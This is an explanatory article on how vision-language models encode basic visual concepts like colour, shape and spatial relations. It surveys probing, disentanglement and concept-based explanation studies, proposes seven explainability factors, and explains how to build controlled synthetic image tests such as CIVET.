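# How Vision-Language Models Represent Basic Visual Concepts: Explainability Factors and Tests

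## Vision-language models and basic visual concepts

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well a text matches an image, and others answer questions about the image in words. People use them to search photo collections, read charts and documents, and describe scenes to users who cannot see them. Given a picture of a red square to the left of a blue circle, a VLM may well name both shapes and both colours. The answer alone does not show how the network encodes "red" or "left of", or whether the answer depended on that encoding.

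A VLM's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one image to the next. The network also computes new numbers for each input, called activations. If a VLM has an encoding of "red", it is some pattern in the activations, so it helps to know where in the model they arise.

### From image to answer

A contrastive model turns the image into one list of numbers (a vector), turns the text into another of the same length, and compares the two. The best-known example is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and a learned linear map carries the output of each into a shared space. The score for an image vector v and a text vector t is their cosine similarity:

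s(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each training step computes all N × N scores for a batch of N pairs, then adjusts the weights to raise the N scores of the true pairs and lower the rest.

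To classify the picture of the square and circle, someone writes candidate captions and the model ranks them by s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a red square to the left of a blue circle" scores 0.30, the same caption with "green" for "red" scores 0.28, and "a photo of a dog" scores 0.15. CLIP multiplies the scores by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and then converts them into probabilities. At 100, the red caption gets about 88%, the green one about 12% and the dog almost none. So small differences in angle decide the ranking. The ranking covers only the captions supplied, and a single score does not show how much "red", "square" or "left of" contributed to it. To isolate one concept, a tester has to compare captions that differ only in that concept.

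A generative VLM writes its answer instead. It has a vision encoder, a language model and a small network (the connector) that links them. For example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL might receive a version of the picture that is 448 pixels on each side, with the question "What colour is the square?"

The model first cuts the image into patches. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the patch size as 14 pixels, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Some lie inside the red square, some straddle an edge, and many show only background. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers and updates it through 32 layers. An activation at this stage is the vector for one patch after one layer. Within a layer, attention updates each patch's vector using the vectors of other patches. In most layers, attention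 is limited to a 112-pixel window, and it covers the whole image in only four of the 32.

According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), the connector then joins the vectors of each group of four adjacent patches and passes them through a two-layer network, which reduces the 1,024 patches to 256 visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model works on, usually a word or part of one. The activation here is one vector per visual token, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. These vectors enter the language model's context like those of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The language model computes a new vector for every token, visual or textual, at every layer. It then uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. If the model answers correctly, "red" has the highest probability.

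VLM designs differ in ways that affect where to look for a concept. Qwen3-VL, the successor model, also feeds features from three levels of its vision encoder directly into the first three layers of its language model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Information about colour can therefore reach the language model by more than one route. The two types of VLM also overlap. The generative model LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, so a finding about how that encoder handles colour is also relevant to LLaVA, but only to its first stage. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes adapting a generative model, Qwen3.5, for matching by removing its output layer and using the vector at its last token.

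### Attributes, values and relations

Basic visual concepts are elementary visible properties and relations, such as colour, shape, size, texture, number and relative position. An attribute is a dimension along which objects vary, such as colour, and a value is a place on that dimension, such as red. The square in the example has the value "red" for colour and "square" for shape. A model could detect red and green without representing them as two values of one attribute, so evidence that it detects a value is not yet evidence that it represents the attribute.

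A relation such as "left of" holds between two objects and is not a property of either one alone. The order of the objects matters, so if the square is to the left of the circle, the circle is not to the left of the square. Position can be a property of one object or a relation between two, so *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (Araújo, Maia and Pedrini, 2025) tests absolute position (the square is in the left half of the image) separately from relative position (the square is to the left of the circle).

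These concepts suit controlled study because the experimenter can know the right answer for certain. When a program draws a red square at set coordinates, its colour and position are known without relying on an annotator's judgement. The program can also redraw the square in green without changing any other pixel, so if the model's answer changes, the colour change caused it. Photographs rarely allow this because the properties of the things they show tend to occur together. Fire engines, for example, are red, but they are also large and usually on roads.

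Araújo and colleagues make a related criticism of ordinary collections of image questions, which cover scenes, actions, sentiment and colours. Each concept appears only a few times, so a good result does not show that a model has learned any particular one. Their own framework generates many differently worded questions about a single concept. What'sUp, a photographic test set, applies the same principle to spatial relations. Trott explains in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that the model has to choose between captions that place a mug on, under, to the left of or to the right of the same table.

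It is hard to vary one visual concept without changing another. Pure red and pure blue differ in brightness as well as hue. Adding a third circle increases both the count and the coloured area. Reversing "left of" requires moving at least one object, which changes its absolute position. The usual remedy is to vary the unwanted property across the set of images so that it no longer predicts the answer.

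### What "the model represents red" can mean

The sentence "the model represents red" can make any of three claims:

1. The model answers correctly. Asked about the colour of objects in many pictures, it says "red" for the red ones and not for the others.
2. Its activations carry the information. Someone with access to the activations alone could work out which objects were red.
3. It uses that information. The colour information in the activations helps to produce the answer.

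Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". They found that some require only that an internal state carry information, some that the information be in a usable format, and some that the system actually use it. They do not choose among these conceptions, because each serves different research.

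Carrying information about an input is a weak criterion for representing it. On the most permissive definition, any state that varies with the input represents it, so even the image file represents the red square. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that needs much further processing before anything can act on it. This is one reason researchers prefer to read activations with a deliberately simple classifier, usually a linear probe.

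Philosophers tend to require more before calling something a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside it and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require that the system use the information to perform its task.

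In practice, one of the three claims can be true of a model when another is not. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to count between one and four objects in synthetic images. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NEXT, linear probes recovered the right number from the vision encoder in 94% of cases and from the connector in 96%, while the model's written answers were right in 81%. For spatial relations, the written answers were right more often than the probes. This could mean that the encoder represents position poorly. It could also be because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches before probing, which may lose information about where objects are.

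*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) uses a task in which one squiggle is marked in a first image and the model must choose which of four squiggles in a second image matches it. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A probe that read the activations at the position where the model produces its answer reached 64%. Zhang then removed the part of the activations that the probe was reading, or amplified it up to four times, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The activations therefore contained information about the correct match that the model's answer did not depend on, at least not through that layer in that form. Matching squiggles across two images is harder than naming a colour, so the size of the gap may differ for a concept like "red".

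A model can also answer correctly without using the encoded colour. Asked about the colour of a strawberry, it might answer "red" because strawberries usually are, even if its activations also encode the colour of the strawberry in the image. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against concluding that a model uses information just because a classifier can recover it. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

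### Interpretability and explainability

Research on these questions is called both interpretability and explainability, and researchers disagree on how the two differ. *GFGE* (2026) finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, in that transparent workings make it possible to explain a model's outputs. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but not every interpretable model is explainable, because an understandable model may still not yield a valid explanation. A third group uses the terms interchangeably.

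Researchers who distinguish interpretability from explainability usually use the first term for how a model works and whether a person can predict its output, and the second for why it gave a particular answer. For the red square, interpretability means knowing how the network encodes colour in general, while explainability means knowing why it said "red" this time. The US standards institute NIST (2021) argued that the two are distinct requirements. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*, call the distinction nebulous and treat the terms as synonyms.

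The choice makes little difference to the study of basic concepts. An experimenter needs measurable properties of an encoding that help people understand or predict the model. There are separate tests for seven such explainability factors, which range from the accuracy of the model's answers to the faithfulness of its stated reasons.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A high score on image questions does not prove even the first claim, that the model answers correctly about what is in the picture, because models can answer many of the questions without the picture. When *MMGist* (2026) gave language models only the text of the questions, they got 66.7% right on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge.

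Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld the images from four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the text reveals about the answers. But luck cannot explain another of their results, in which a small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10% on average. A test's format can also reveal the answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% on one five-option task with a fixed layout when the images were removed.

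Some benchmarks do require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. But an overall score combines colour questions with all the others, so a model can score well and still fail on questions about "left of".

The score also doesn't measure activations, so it cannot settle whether they carry the information, whether the score is high or low. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, trace much of the poor performance they studied to how the language model handled good visual representations. A model that needs the image to answer may still not be using it for the concept in question. For example, when asked for the colour of a fire engine, it has to use the image to find the fire engine, but can then answer "red" because fire engines are usually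 red.

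## What makes a concept representation explainable

Several research groups have proposed measurements to answer questions that benchmark scores leave open. The groups started from different concerns: whether a model's simple concepts combine into complex ones the way people would combine them, whether each property has its own place in the representation, and whether people can follow an explanation built from concepts at all. The seven explainability factors draw on all of this work.

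### Building complex concepts from simple ones

Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* whether VLMs learn simple concepts such as colours and shapes merely by matching images with captions. They tested CLIP; ViLT, which processes image and text together from the start; and ALBEF, which encodes them separately and then combines them. All three are early models, so the scores are outdated, but the method shows how a concept can be useful without being interpretable.

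They first chose a list of simple concepts and put each into a sentence, such as "this is ripe". They then scored the image against every sentence, so N concepts gave N scores, which they called concept activations. These scores are outputs of the model's matching step, not the internal activations that a probe reads. For a picture of a red square, a good model would give high scores to "red" and "square" and low ones to "green" and "circle".

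Next they trained a linear classifier, the composition model, to name a complex concept from these scores. For a complex concept q, such as "red square", it computes

H_q(e) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N

where e_i is the score for simple concept i and w_i is the weight the classifier has learned for it. The ideal weights are easy to write down: 1 for "red", 1 for "square" and 0 for everything else. Training may find others. Suppose every red square in the training images sits on a green background, which raises the model's score for "green". The classifier can then put weight on "green" and still name the red squares correctly. Yun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red-winged blackbird in front of a green background.

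They measured two things. Usefulness is the classifier's accuracy on new images. The interpretability metric checks whether the classifier relies on the right concepts. It compares a classifier trained on the VLM's scores (H^pred) with one trained on true concept labels (H^gt), and gives both of them the true labels (e^gt) at test time:

Δ = accuracy of H^gt on e^gt − accuracy of H^pred on e^gt

If the first classifier has learned roughly the right weights, it should work well with the true labels, and Δ will be close to 0. If it was relying on the green background, it can no longer do so with the true labels, and Δ grows.

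One of the two datasets was CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. The classifier trained on true labels identified the species in 98.0% of cases. The classifiers trained on VLM scores did as follows:

| Model | Usefulness (accuracy with the VLM's scores) | Accuracy with true labels | Gap Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
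| CLIP | 52.6% | 8.0% | 90.0 |
| ViLT | 40.1% | 9.2% | 88.8 |
| ALBEF | 44.6% | 7.6% | 90.4 |

The classifier reached 52.6% accuracy with CLIP's scores, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so the scores were clearly useful. But accuracy fell to 8.0% when the correct labels replaced these scores, because the classifier had given high weights to many wrong concepts. Only 37.6% of the concepts with the highest weights belonged to the species in question, and the classifier did not pick out all the right ones for any species.

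The other dataset, MIT-States, pairs one attribute with one object, as in "ripe apple". True labels raised CLIP's result there from 20.4% to 47.7% on a measure that combines accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairings, though the classifier trained on true labels reached 99.9%. Yun and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to complexity, since a bird species involves many more attributes than a ripe apple.

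They also replaced the concept sentences with random directions, which made the scores meaningless, and retrained the classifier. It reached 19.3% on MIT-States, against 20.4% with the real concepts. The scores' usefulness therefore came mostly from CLIP's image encoder and hardly at all from the words attached to them. Scores labelled "red", "ripe" and "round" can look like an explanation even when the labels add little to the classifier's performance.

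It is less clear how much of the 90-point gap on CUB comes from the models. Yun and colleagues used labels that give every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, so the label describes a bird's tail even when a branch hides it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these species-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier they trained on the individual annotations identified the species just 37.5% of the time. The 98.0% reference therefore probably depends heavily on the labels working as a lookup table for species. A low CLIP score for a hidden tail may also have been correct.

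The change of scale is another complication, because a classifier trained on graded scores then receives only zeros and ones. Yun and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Suppose one model scores red birds 1 for "red" and 0 for "black", and another scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Both could lead to the same weights and the same Δ, although the first model is more accurate. The comparison with random directions needs no concept labels, so it avoids these problems and is the stronger evidence that the named concepts contributed little.

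### Which concepts to test

Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*. They argued that earlier studies disagreed because they used different prompts, some of which gave the answer away by including the category name. On CUB, CLIP identified 63.1% of birds from the species name alone, 63.5% with suitable descriptions added, and 62.1% with random ones added. With descriptions but no names, accuracy fell to 5.3%. Prompts that combine names and descriptions therefore make CLIP look as if it recognises the described features when it is mostly matching names.

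Other prompts made CLIP look worse than it was. Some described traits that a typical photograph doesn't show, such as a bird being nocturnal. Others used bird experts' terms, such as "crested head pattern", which may be a poor way to test a model trained on internet captions, even for features it does recognise.

Zang and colleagues therefore let the models help choose the concepts. They took three million captioned images, had a language model suggest visual features of the objects in the captions, and ranked the features by how well CLIP's image scores agreed with the language model's judgement of which features applied. They then trained a linear classifier on the scores for the selected concepts, much as in the earlier study, and assessed it on four criteria:

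- **Intervention accuracy** is the classifier's accuracy after the tester replaces CLIP's scores with 1 for each concept that belongs to the category and 0 for the rest. A language model decides which concepts belong.
- **Precision** is the share of the concepts contributing most to a correct classification that human annotators say describe the image.
- **Thoroughness** is the share of the important visible concepts that appear among those top contributors.
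- **Generalizability** is how far the concepts help with categories or datasets outside the ones used for learning them.

Precision and thoroughness can differ. Suppose the top two concepts for a picture of a red square are "red" and "wooden", and annotators list the visible features as "red", "square" and "smooth". Precision is then one half and thoroughness is one third.

On CUB, concepts that a language model proposed without any check against images gave 68.5% classification accuracy but only 3.6% intervention accuracy, 24.2% precision and 27.0% thoroughness. Concepts selected with CLIP's help gave 83.4% classification accuracy, 44.6% intervention accuracy, 67.3% precision and 71.0% thoroughness. As in the earlier study, classification accuracy was respectable even when the concepts were poor. The higher scores with CLIP's help show that the choice of concepts matters a great deal.

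The two studies are compatible because they answer different questions. Yun and colleagues tested whether CLIP had learned the concepts on a list from bird experts, while Zang and colleagues searched for concepts that CLIP had learned. Zang and colleagues also used a larger version of CLIP and relied on a language model to determine which concepts counted as correct. Selecting concepts this way makes sense for building a classifier that people can inspect. It would be circular in a test of whether a VLM represents "red" or "left of", so the tester should fix the list before seeing any results.

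### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Both of these studies judge concepts by the scores a model gives to sentences. An older line of research examines whether each number in a representation stands for a single property. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each number does. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores for evaluating such representations. The scores apply when the experimenter knows the true properties of every image, as with computer-generated pictures.

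The method starts by training one predictor per property, such as colour or shape, that takes the numbers in the representation (the code variables) as its input. The predictor must reveal how much it relies on each variable. Call the importance of variable i for property j R_ij. Dividing by the variable's total importance across all K properties gives its share for each one:

P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + R_i2 + … + R_iK)

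The disentanglement score of variable i is then

D_i = 1 + P_i1 log_K P_i1 + P_i2 log_K P_i2 + … + P_iK log_K P_iK

Each logarithm is zero or negative, so spreading the shares out lowers the score (a share of 0 adds nothing). D_i is 1 if the variable matters for only one property and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.

For example, if the properties are colour, shape and horizontal position, a variable might have a share of 0.8 for colour, 0.2 for shape and 0 for position. The colour term is then 0.8 × log₃ 0.8 = −0.162, the shape term is 0.2 × log₃ 0.2 = −0.293, and D_i = 1 − 0.162 − 0.293 = 0.545. The score for the whole representation is the average of D_i over all variables, weighted by importance, so variables that predict nothing have almost no effect on it.

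Completeness, conversely, measures how few variables it takes to capture one property. It uses the same kind of formula, applied to each property's shares across the variables. If colour depends equally on two variables out of ten, its completeness is 1 − log₁₀ 2, or about 0.70. Informativeness is the error in predicting each property, so lower is better.

Eastwood and Williams tried the scores on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle. They compared four methods of compressing each image into ten numbers. With random forests as predictors, InfoGAN had the best disentanglement, at 0.91, with a prediction error of 0.13. A variational autoencoder had lower disentanglement, at 0.86, but a smaller error of 0.09. With a linear predictor, InfoGAN's disentanglement fell to 0.75 for the same representation, so the score depends on the predictor as well as the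 representation.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises this formula, arguing that a variable should score highly if it reflects one property well and the others equally poorly. In the example above, moving half of the 0.2 share from shape to position lowers D_i from 0.545 to 0.418, even though colour's share stays the same.

The disentanglement score also examines variables one at a time, which is a deeper problem for VLMs. Suppose a representation has two numbers, c₁ = colour + shape and c₂ = colour − shape, with both properties on the same numerical scale. Each number depends equally on both properties, so disentanglement is 0. But (c₁ + c₂)/2 gives colour exactly, and (c₁ − c₂)/2 gives shape. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for linear mixtures in general and adds a score called explicitness, which measures how powerful a predictor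 must be to extract a property. The mixed representation gets a perfect explicitness score.

CLIP's training objective depends on the angles between vectors and doesn't require their individual entries to correspond to colour or shape. A VLM can therefore get a low disentanglement score even if it distinguishes the two, because it may encode each along a direction that combines many entries. This is why most researchers studying VLMs look for concept vectors.

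The teapot images also contain only one object each. In the picture of a red square and a blue circle, a model has to represent which colour goes with which shape. A list of the concepts present (red, blue, square, circle) would stay the same if the objects swapped colours. None of the scores described so far detects when a model pairs colours with the wrong shapes, which is known as a binding failure.

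### Test images and human readers

The measurements also depend on choices unrelated to the model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied three of these choices in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using non-VLM image classifiers.

The first factor is the probe dataset, the labelled images used to find a concept in the model. One study computed vectors for 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. The study suggests that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The choice of dataset also affected the labels given to individual units. Of 123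 units, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets, including one labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

A vector for "red" is a direction that separates red from non-red things in a particular set of images, so it may partly encode whatever else was typical of the red things in that set. One remedy, which Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, is to use probe images that resemble the model's training data. For basic concepts, another remedy is to use computer-drawn images.

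Their second finding is that the concepts were harder to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain. Linear classifiers trained on features from a standard image network had a median score, on a measure of average precision, of 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, the median was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for species. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" and "shower" suggests that the classifier detects those objects first and infers the room from them. But if a network can recognise a species far more easily than a bill shape, it is probably not inferring the species from the bill. Colours and simple shapes may well be easier to learn, but a tester should check.

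Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to use explanations of different lengths. With 8 concepts, participants recognised 71.7% of those present in an image and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The paper proposes an upper limit of 32, which seems high given that recognition had already dropped to 61.0% at 16. Even short explanations did little to help people predict the model's output. They were correct 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts, compared with 60.0% after only looking at example images.

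### Seven explainability factors

The table groups the properties that these and later studies measure. Three of the factors correspond to the three meanings of "the model represents red." Answer accuracy means that the model answers correctly, decodability means that it carries the information, and causal use means that it uses that information.

| Factor | Question | Test | What a pass shows | What a pass cannot show |
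|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer accuracy | Does the model answer questions about the concept correctly? | Ask about controlled images in which the concept varies and other properties do not give it away | The model can do the task on images like these | How it encodes the concept |
| 2. Decodability | Can a simple classifier read the concept from the activations? | Train a linear probe and try it on new images | The activations carry the information in an accessible form | That the model uses the information |
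| 3. Stability | Does the concept keep the same representation in different contexts? | Find the concept with one set of objects, scenes or wordings and look for it with another | The encoding carries over to the contexts tested | That it carries over to others, or affects the answer |
| 4. Separation and binding | Does the model keep concepts apart and attach each to the right object? | Change one property and check the rest; swap colours between two objects | The model distinguishes a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle | That it can still do so in a crowded scene |
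| 5. Causal use | Does changing the concept change the answer as expected? | Edit the image, or steer the activations | The answer depends on what the tester changed | That the answer depends on nothing else |
| 6. Human agreement | Does the model draw boundaries and similarities where people do? | Compare its naming and similarity judgements with people's | People can predict how the model will apply the concept | That it reaches its judgements as people do |
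| 7. Faithful report | Are the model's stated reasons the ones that determined its answer? | Change a factor that affects the answer and see whether the stated reasons reflect it | The reasons matched the causes in the cases tested | That the model's other explanations are honest or complete |

Some of these factors come almost directly from the frameworks above. Decodability is close to informativeness. The separation half of factor 4 is a looser version of disentanglement that allows directions as well as single variables. Stability covers generalizability and the probe-dataset problem. Precision and thoroughness contribute to human agreement, since people decide whether a concept fits the image.

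Testing causal use required other methods. Yun and colleagues' intervention changes the input to a separate classifier that they added after the VLM. It leaves the VLM's own processing untouched, so it does not test whether the VLM uses the concept. Faithful report comes from work on written explanations. For example, *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes scores for how faithful these explanations are to the image. The list omits the number of concepts people can handle because this limits explanations and readers, however well the model encodes each concept.

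This list groups properties from separate studies and is not an agreed standard. Someone else could reasonably split separation from binding, or treat stability as a condition on all the other factors. Researchers have not agreed on even the basic terms. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, found that the definition of "concept" varies across the literature, and *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) calls the notion "quite subjective". According to *CFM* (2026), most methods for evaluating explanations do not directly apply to concepts a model learned without labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe formal conditions for an interpretable concept as a difficult open problem. They settled for minimum requirements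 of accuracy, separation, and the absence of hidden information and unwanted correlations.

### Whether to combine the factors into one score

A single explainability score would have practical advantages. It would help someone choose between two VLMs when each scores higher on some of the seven factors. Fixing the formula in advance would also make it harder for developers to report only the factors on which their model does well. A single score would also let people track progress from one model to the next.

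It is also reasonable to average one factor over many concepts. Yun and colleagues favour aggregate measures because few datasets label every concept in an image. An apple labelled "red", for example, may also be ripe and round. This reason does not justify combining different factors.

Averaging scores across factors lets success on one factor cancel out failure on another. If model A scores 0.95 on decodability and 0.15 on causal use, and model B scores 0.55 on both, their averages are identical. Yet model A is better for searching images by reading colour from the activations, and nearly useless for correcting wrong answers by editing the colour encoding. Zhang's squiggle experiment found a similar split between decodability and causal use.

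Taking the lowest score instead of the average would expose model A's weakness. But it would also rank model B above A for the image search, where A is clearly better. Any other rule needs weights, and the right weights depend on the user's task.

The factors are also measured on different scales. Accuracy of 50% is no better than chance on a question with two options, but far above chance with 200 bird species. Cosine similarity and prediction error use other scales, so a combined score would need a conversion rule for each factor, and the choice of rules could affect which model ranks first.

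The evidence also suggests that a high score on one factor does not guarantee a high score on another. Debole and colleagues found that concept accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated in classifiers that learn their concepts from VLM-generated labels. Eastwood and Williams kept disentanglement and completeness separate because they capture distinct criteria, although an older measure had added two similar quantities together.

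On balance, the case for separate scores is stronger. Someone who needs a ranking can still set a minimum score for each factor that matters to the task and compare the models that meet every minimum. For the image search, they might require high decodability and stability for "red" and ignore the model's stated reasons.

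## Testing answers with controlled images

To test whether a VLM answers correctly about "red", a tester needs images in which the right answer is certain and can be determined only from the colour. A short program that draws shapes can produce them. Image generators such as diffusion models produce more realistic pictures, but they sometimes draw something other than what the prompt describes, which makes the answer key wrong. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi et al., 2025) points out that developers often do not disclose what they trained a VLM on, so the training data may include older synthetic test sets. A program can avoid this problem by drawing new images for every test.

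### Designing the images and questions

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a VLM can name colours, and whether its accuracy depends on the object's shape, size or position. Each image shows one object on a plain background. The object has one of six colours, four shapes and two sizes, and sits in one of nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The program draws every combination:

6 × 4 × 2 × 9 = 432 images

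One of the 432 images shows a large red square at the top left, and five others differ from it only in colour. If the model names all six colours correctly, the colour must have determined its answers. The images form 72 such groups of six. The share of groups with six correct answers is a stricter measure than plain accuracy, and a tester can report both.

Drawing every combination also balances the set. Each colour appears in 72 images, 18 for each shape and 8 for each position, so neither shape nor position helps a model guess the colour. A model that always answers "red" scores 17%, the same as random guessing, but would score 50% if half the objects were red.

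The question should have the same wording for every image, such as "What colour is the object?" followed by the six options. Listing the options rules out answers like "crimson", which are hard to score. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so the tester changes the order until each colour has appeared in each position equally often. Long answers are also hard to score. In a trial run, Rizzoli and colleagues found that most of their models replied with 8 to 15 tokens, so a program looking for an exact match would have marked correct answers wrong. They added the instruction "Answer with as few words as possible", which cut most replies to one or two tokens.

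Size is only a control in this design. With a single object in the picture, "Is the square small?" has no right answer, so tests of size, like tests of "left of", need a second object for comparison. If the red square is always in the left half of the image when it is to the left of the blue circle, a model can answer from the square's position alone. The set should therefore include images where the square is to the left of the circle but both are in the right half.

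Testers should also compare a model's accuracy with random guessing, which is right 17% of the time for six colours, 25% for four shapes and 11% for nine positions. They should show people the same images, with the same wording and options. People's mistakes can reveal that a question is unclear or that a boundary between categories in the answer key is in an odd place.

### How many images a claim needs

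Suppose the model names the colour correctly in 80% of the 432 images. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here that is 80% ± 3.8 percentage points, or roughly 76% to 84%. Each position has only 48 images, so an accuracy of 80% at one position has a wider interval of ± 11.3 points, or roughly 69% to 91%. So a model that scores 80% in the centre and 70% at the top left may be equally good at both.

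Picking the best and worst positions after seeing the results makes this problem worse. Even if the model's true accuracy were 80% at all nine positions, the gap between the best and worst would average about 17 points by chance. Showing that the model is less accurate at the top left therefore takes more images, or a fresh set drawn to test that position. The program could draw each object at eight slightly different spots within its cell. That would make 3,456 images, or 384 per position, and narrow each position's interval to 4 points either way.

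The true uncertainty may be larger, because the formula treats every image as an independent trial, while a model tends to get nearly identical images right or wrong together. The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If the model answers 48 out of 48 correctly, the interval has zero width, but a model with a true accuracy of 94% would also get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

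### CIVET

CIVET uses the same kind of design with a finer grid. Rizzoli and colleagues drew squares, circles, triangles and stars in red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. Each object was matte, glossy or without sheen. They placed each of the 72 objects in every cell of a 9 × 9 grid in turn, which made 5,832 images. They then asked about shape, colour, sheen and absolute position. For position, they divided the grid into nine blocks with labels such as "top left" and "center right". Every question listed its options in shuffled order.

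The test covered four generative models and CLIP, which chose the option whose text vector best matched the image. The two LLaVA-NeXT models have language models of different sizes, but both use CLIP's image encoder, as does Molmo. All five models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but their pattern of errors shows what a controlled test can reveal. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns cover images with two or three objects.

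| Model | Shape | Colour | Sheen | Absolute position | Relative position | Nearest object | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 17 | 50 | 11 | 13 | 50 | 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 98 | 88 | 50 | 42 | 24 | 54 | 30 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 97 | 76 | 64 | 47 | 38 | 59 | 33 |
| Molmo-O 7B | 100 | 98 | 59 | 62 | 24 | 76 | 30 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99 | 99 | 60 | 61 | 46 | 83 | 54 |
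| CLIP | 95 | 95 | 49 | 14 | 20 | 51 | 49 |

Every model could name shapes, and Molmo and Qwen2-VL could also name colours almost perfectly. The larger LLaVA-NeXT did worse on colour than the smaller one, mainly because of cyan. Rizzoli and colleagues report an F1 score for each colour, which is high only if the model identifies most objects of that colour and is usually right when it names that colour. For cyan, the smaller model scored 56% and the larger one 2%. CLIP, the encoder both models share, scored 82% on cyan, its lowest for any colour. The encoder may therefore be part of the problem, but it cannot explain the difference between the two models. The larger model may also have detected cyan but called it something else, such as blue. Probes of the activations can help distinguish a failure to detect the colour from a failure to name it.

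On sheen, no model scored far above the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT had an F1 of 67% for "glossy" and 1% for "matte", as expected of a model that answers "glossy" almost every time. CLIP showed the opposite pattern, favoring "matte". Rizzoli and colleagues did not test people on sheen, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to sheen being hard to see in the drawings.

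#### Where the object is

Accuracy also varied with the object's position. The larger LLaVA-NeXT named the shape correctly in 83% and 90% of images in the two top corners, compared with 100% in almost every cell in the lower part of the picture. Each cell has 72 images, so the model made about 12 and 7 errors in the corners, compared with about two in each at its overall accuracy. Twelve errors are far too many to be chance, but one of the 81 cells could easily reach seven by luck. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT was also least accurate in the top corners, which makes a real effect more likely. Rizzoli and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on the last visual tokens, which come from the bottom of the image.

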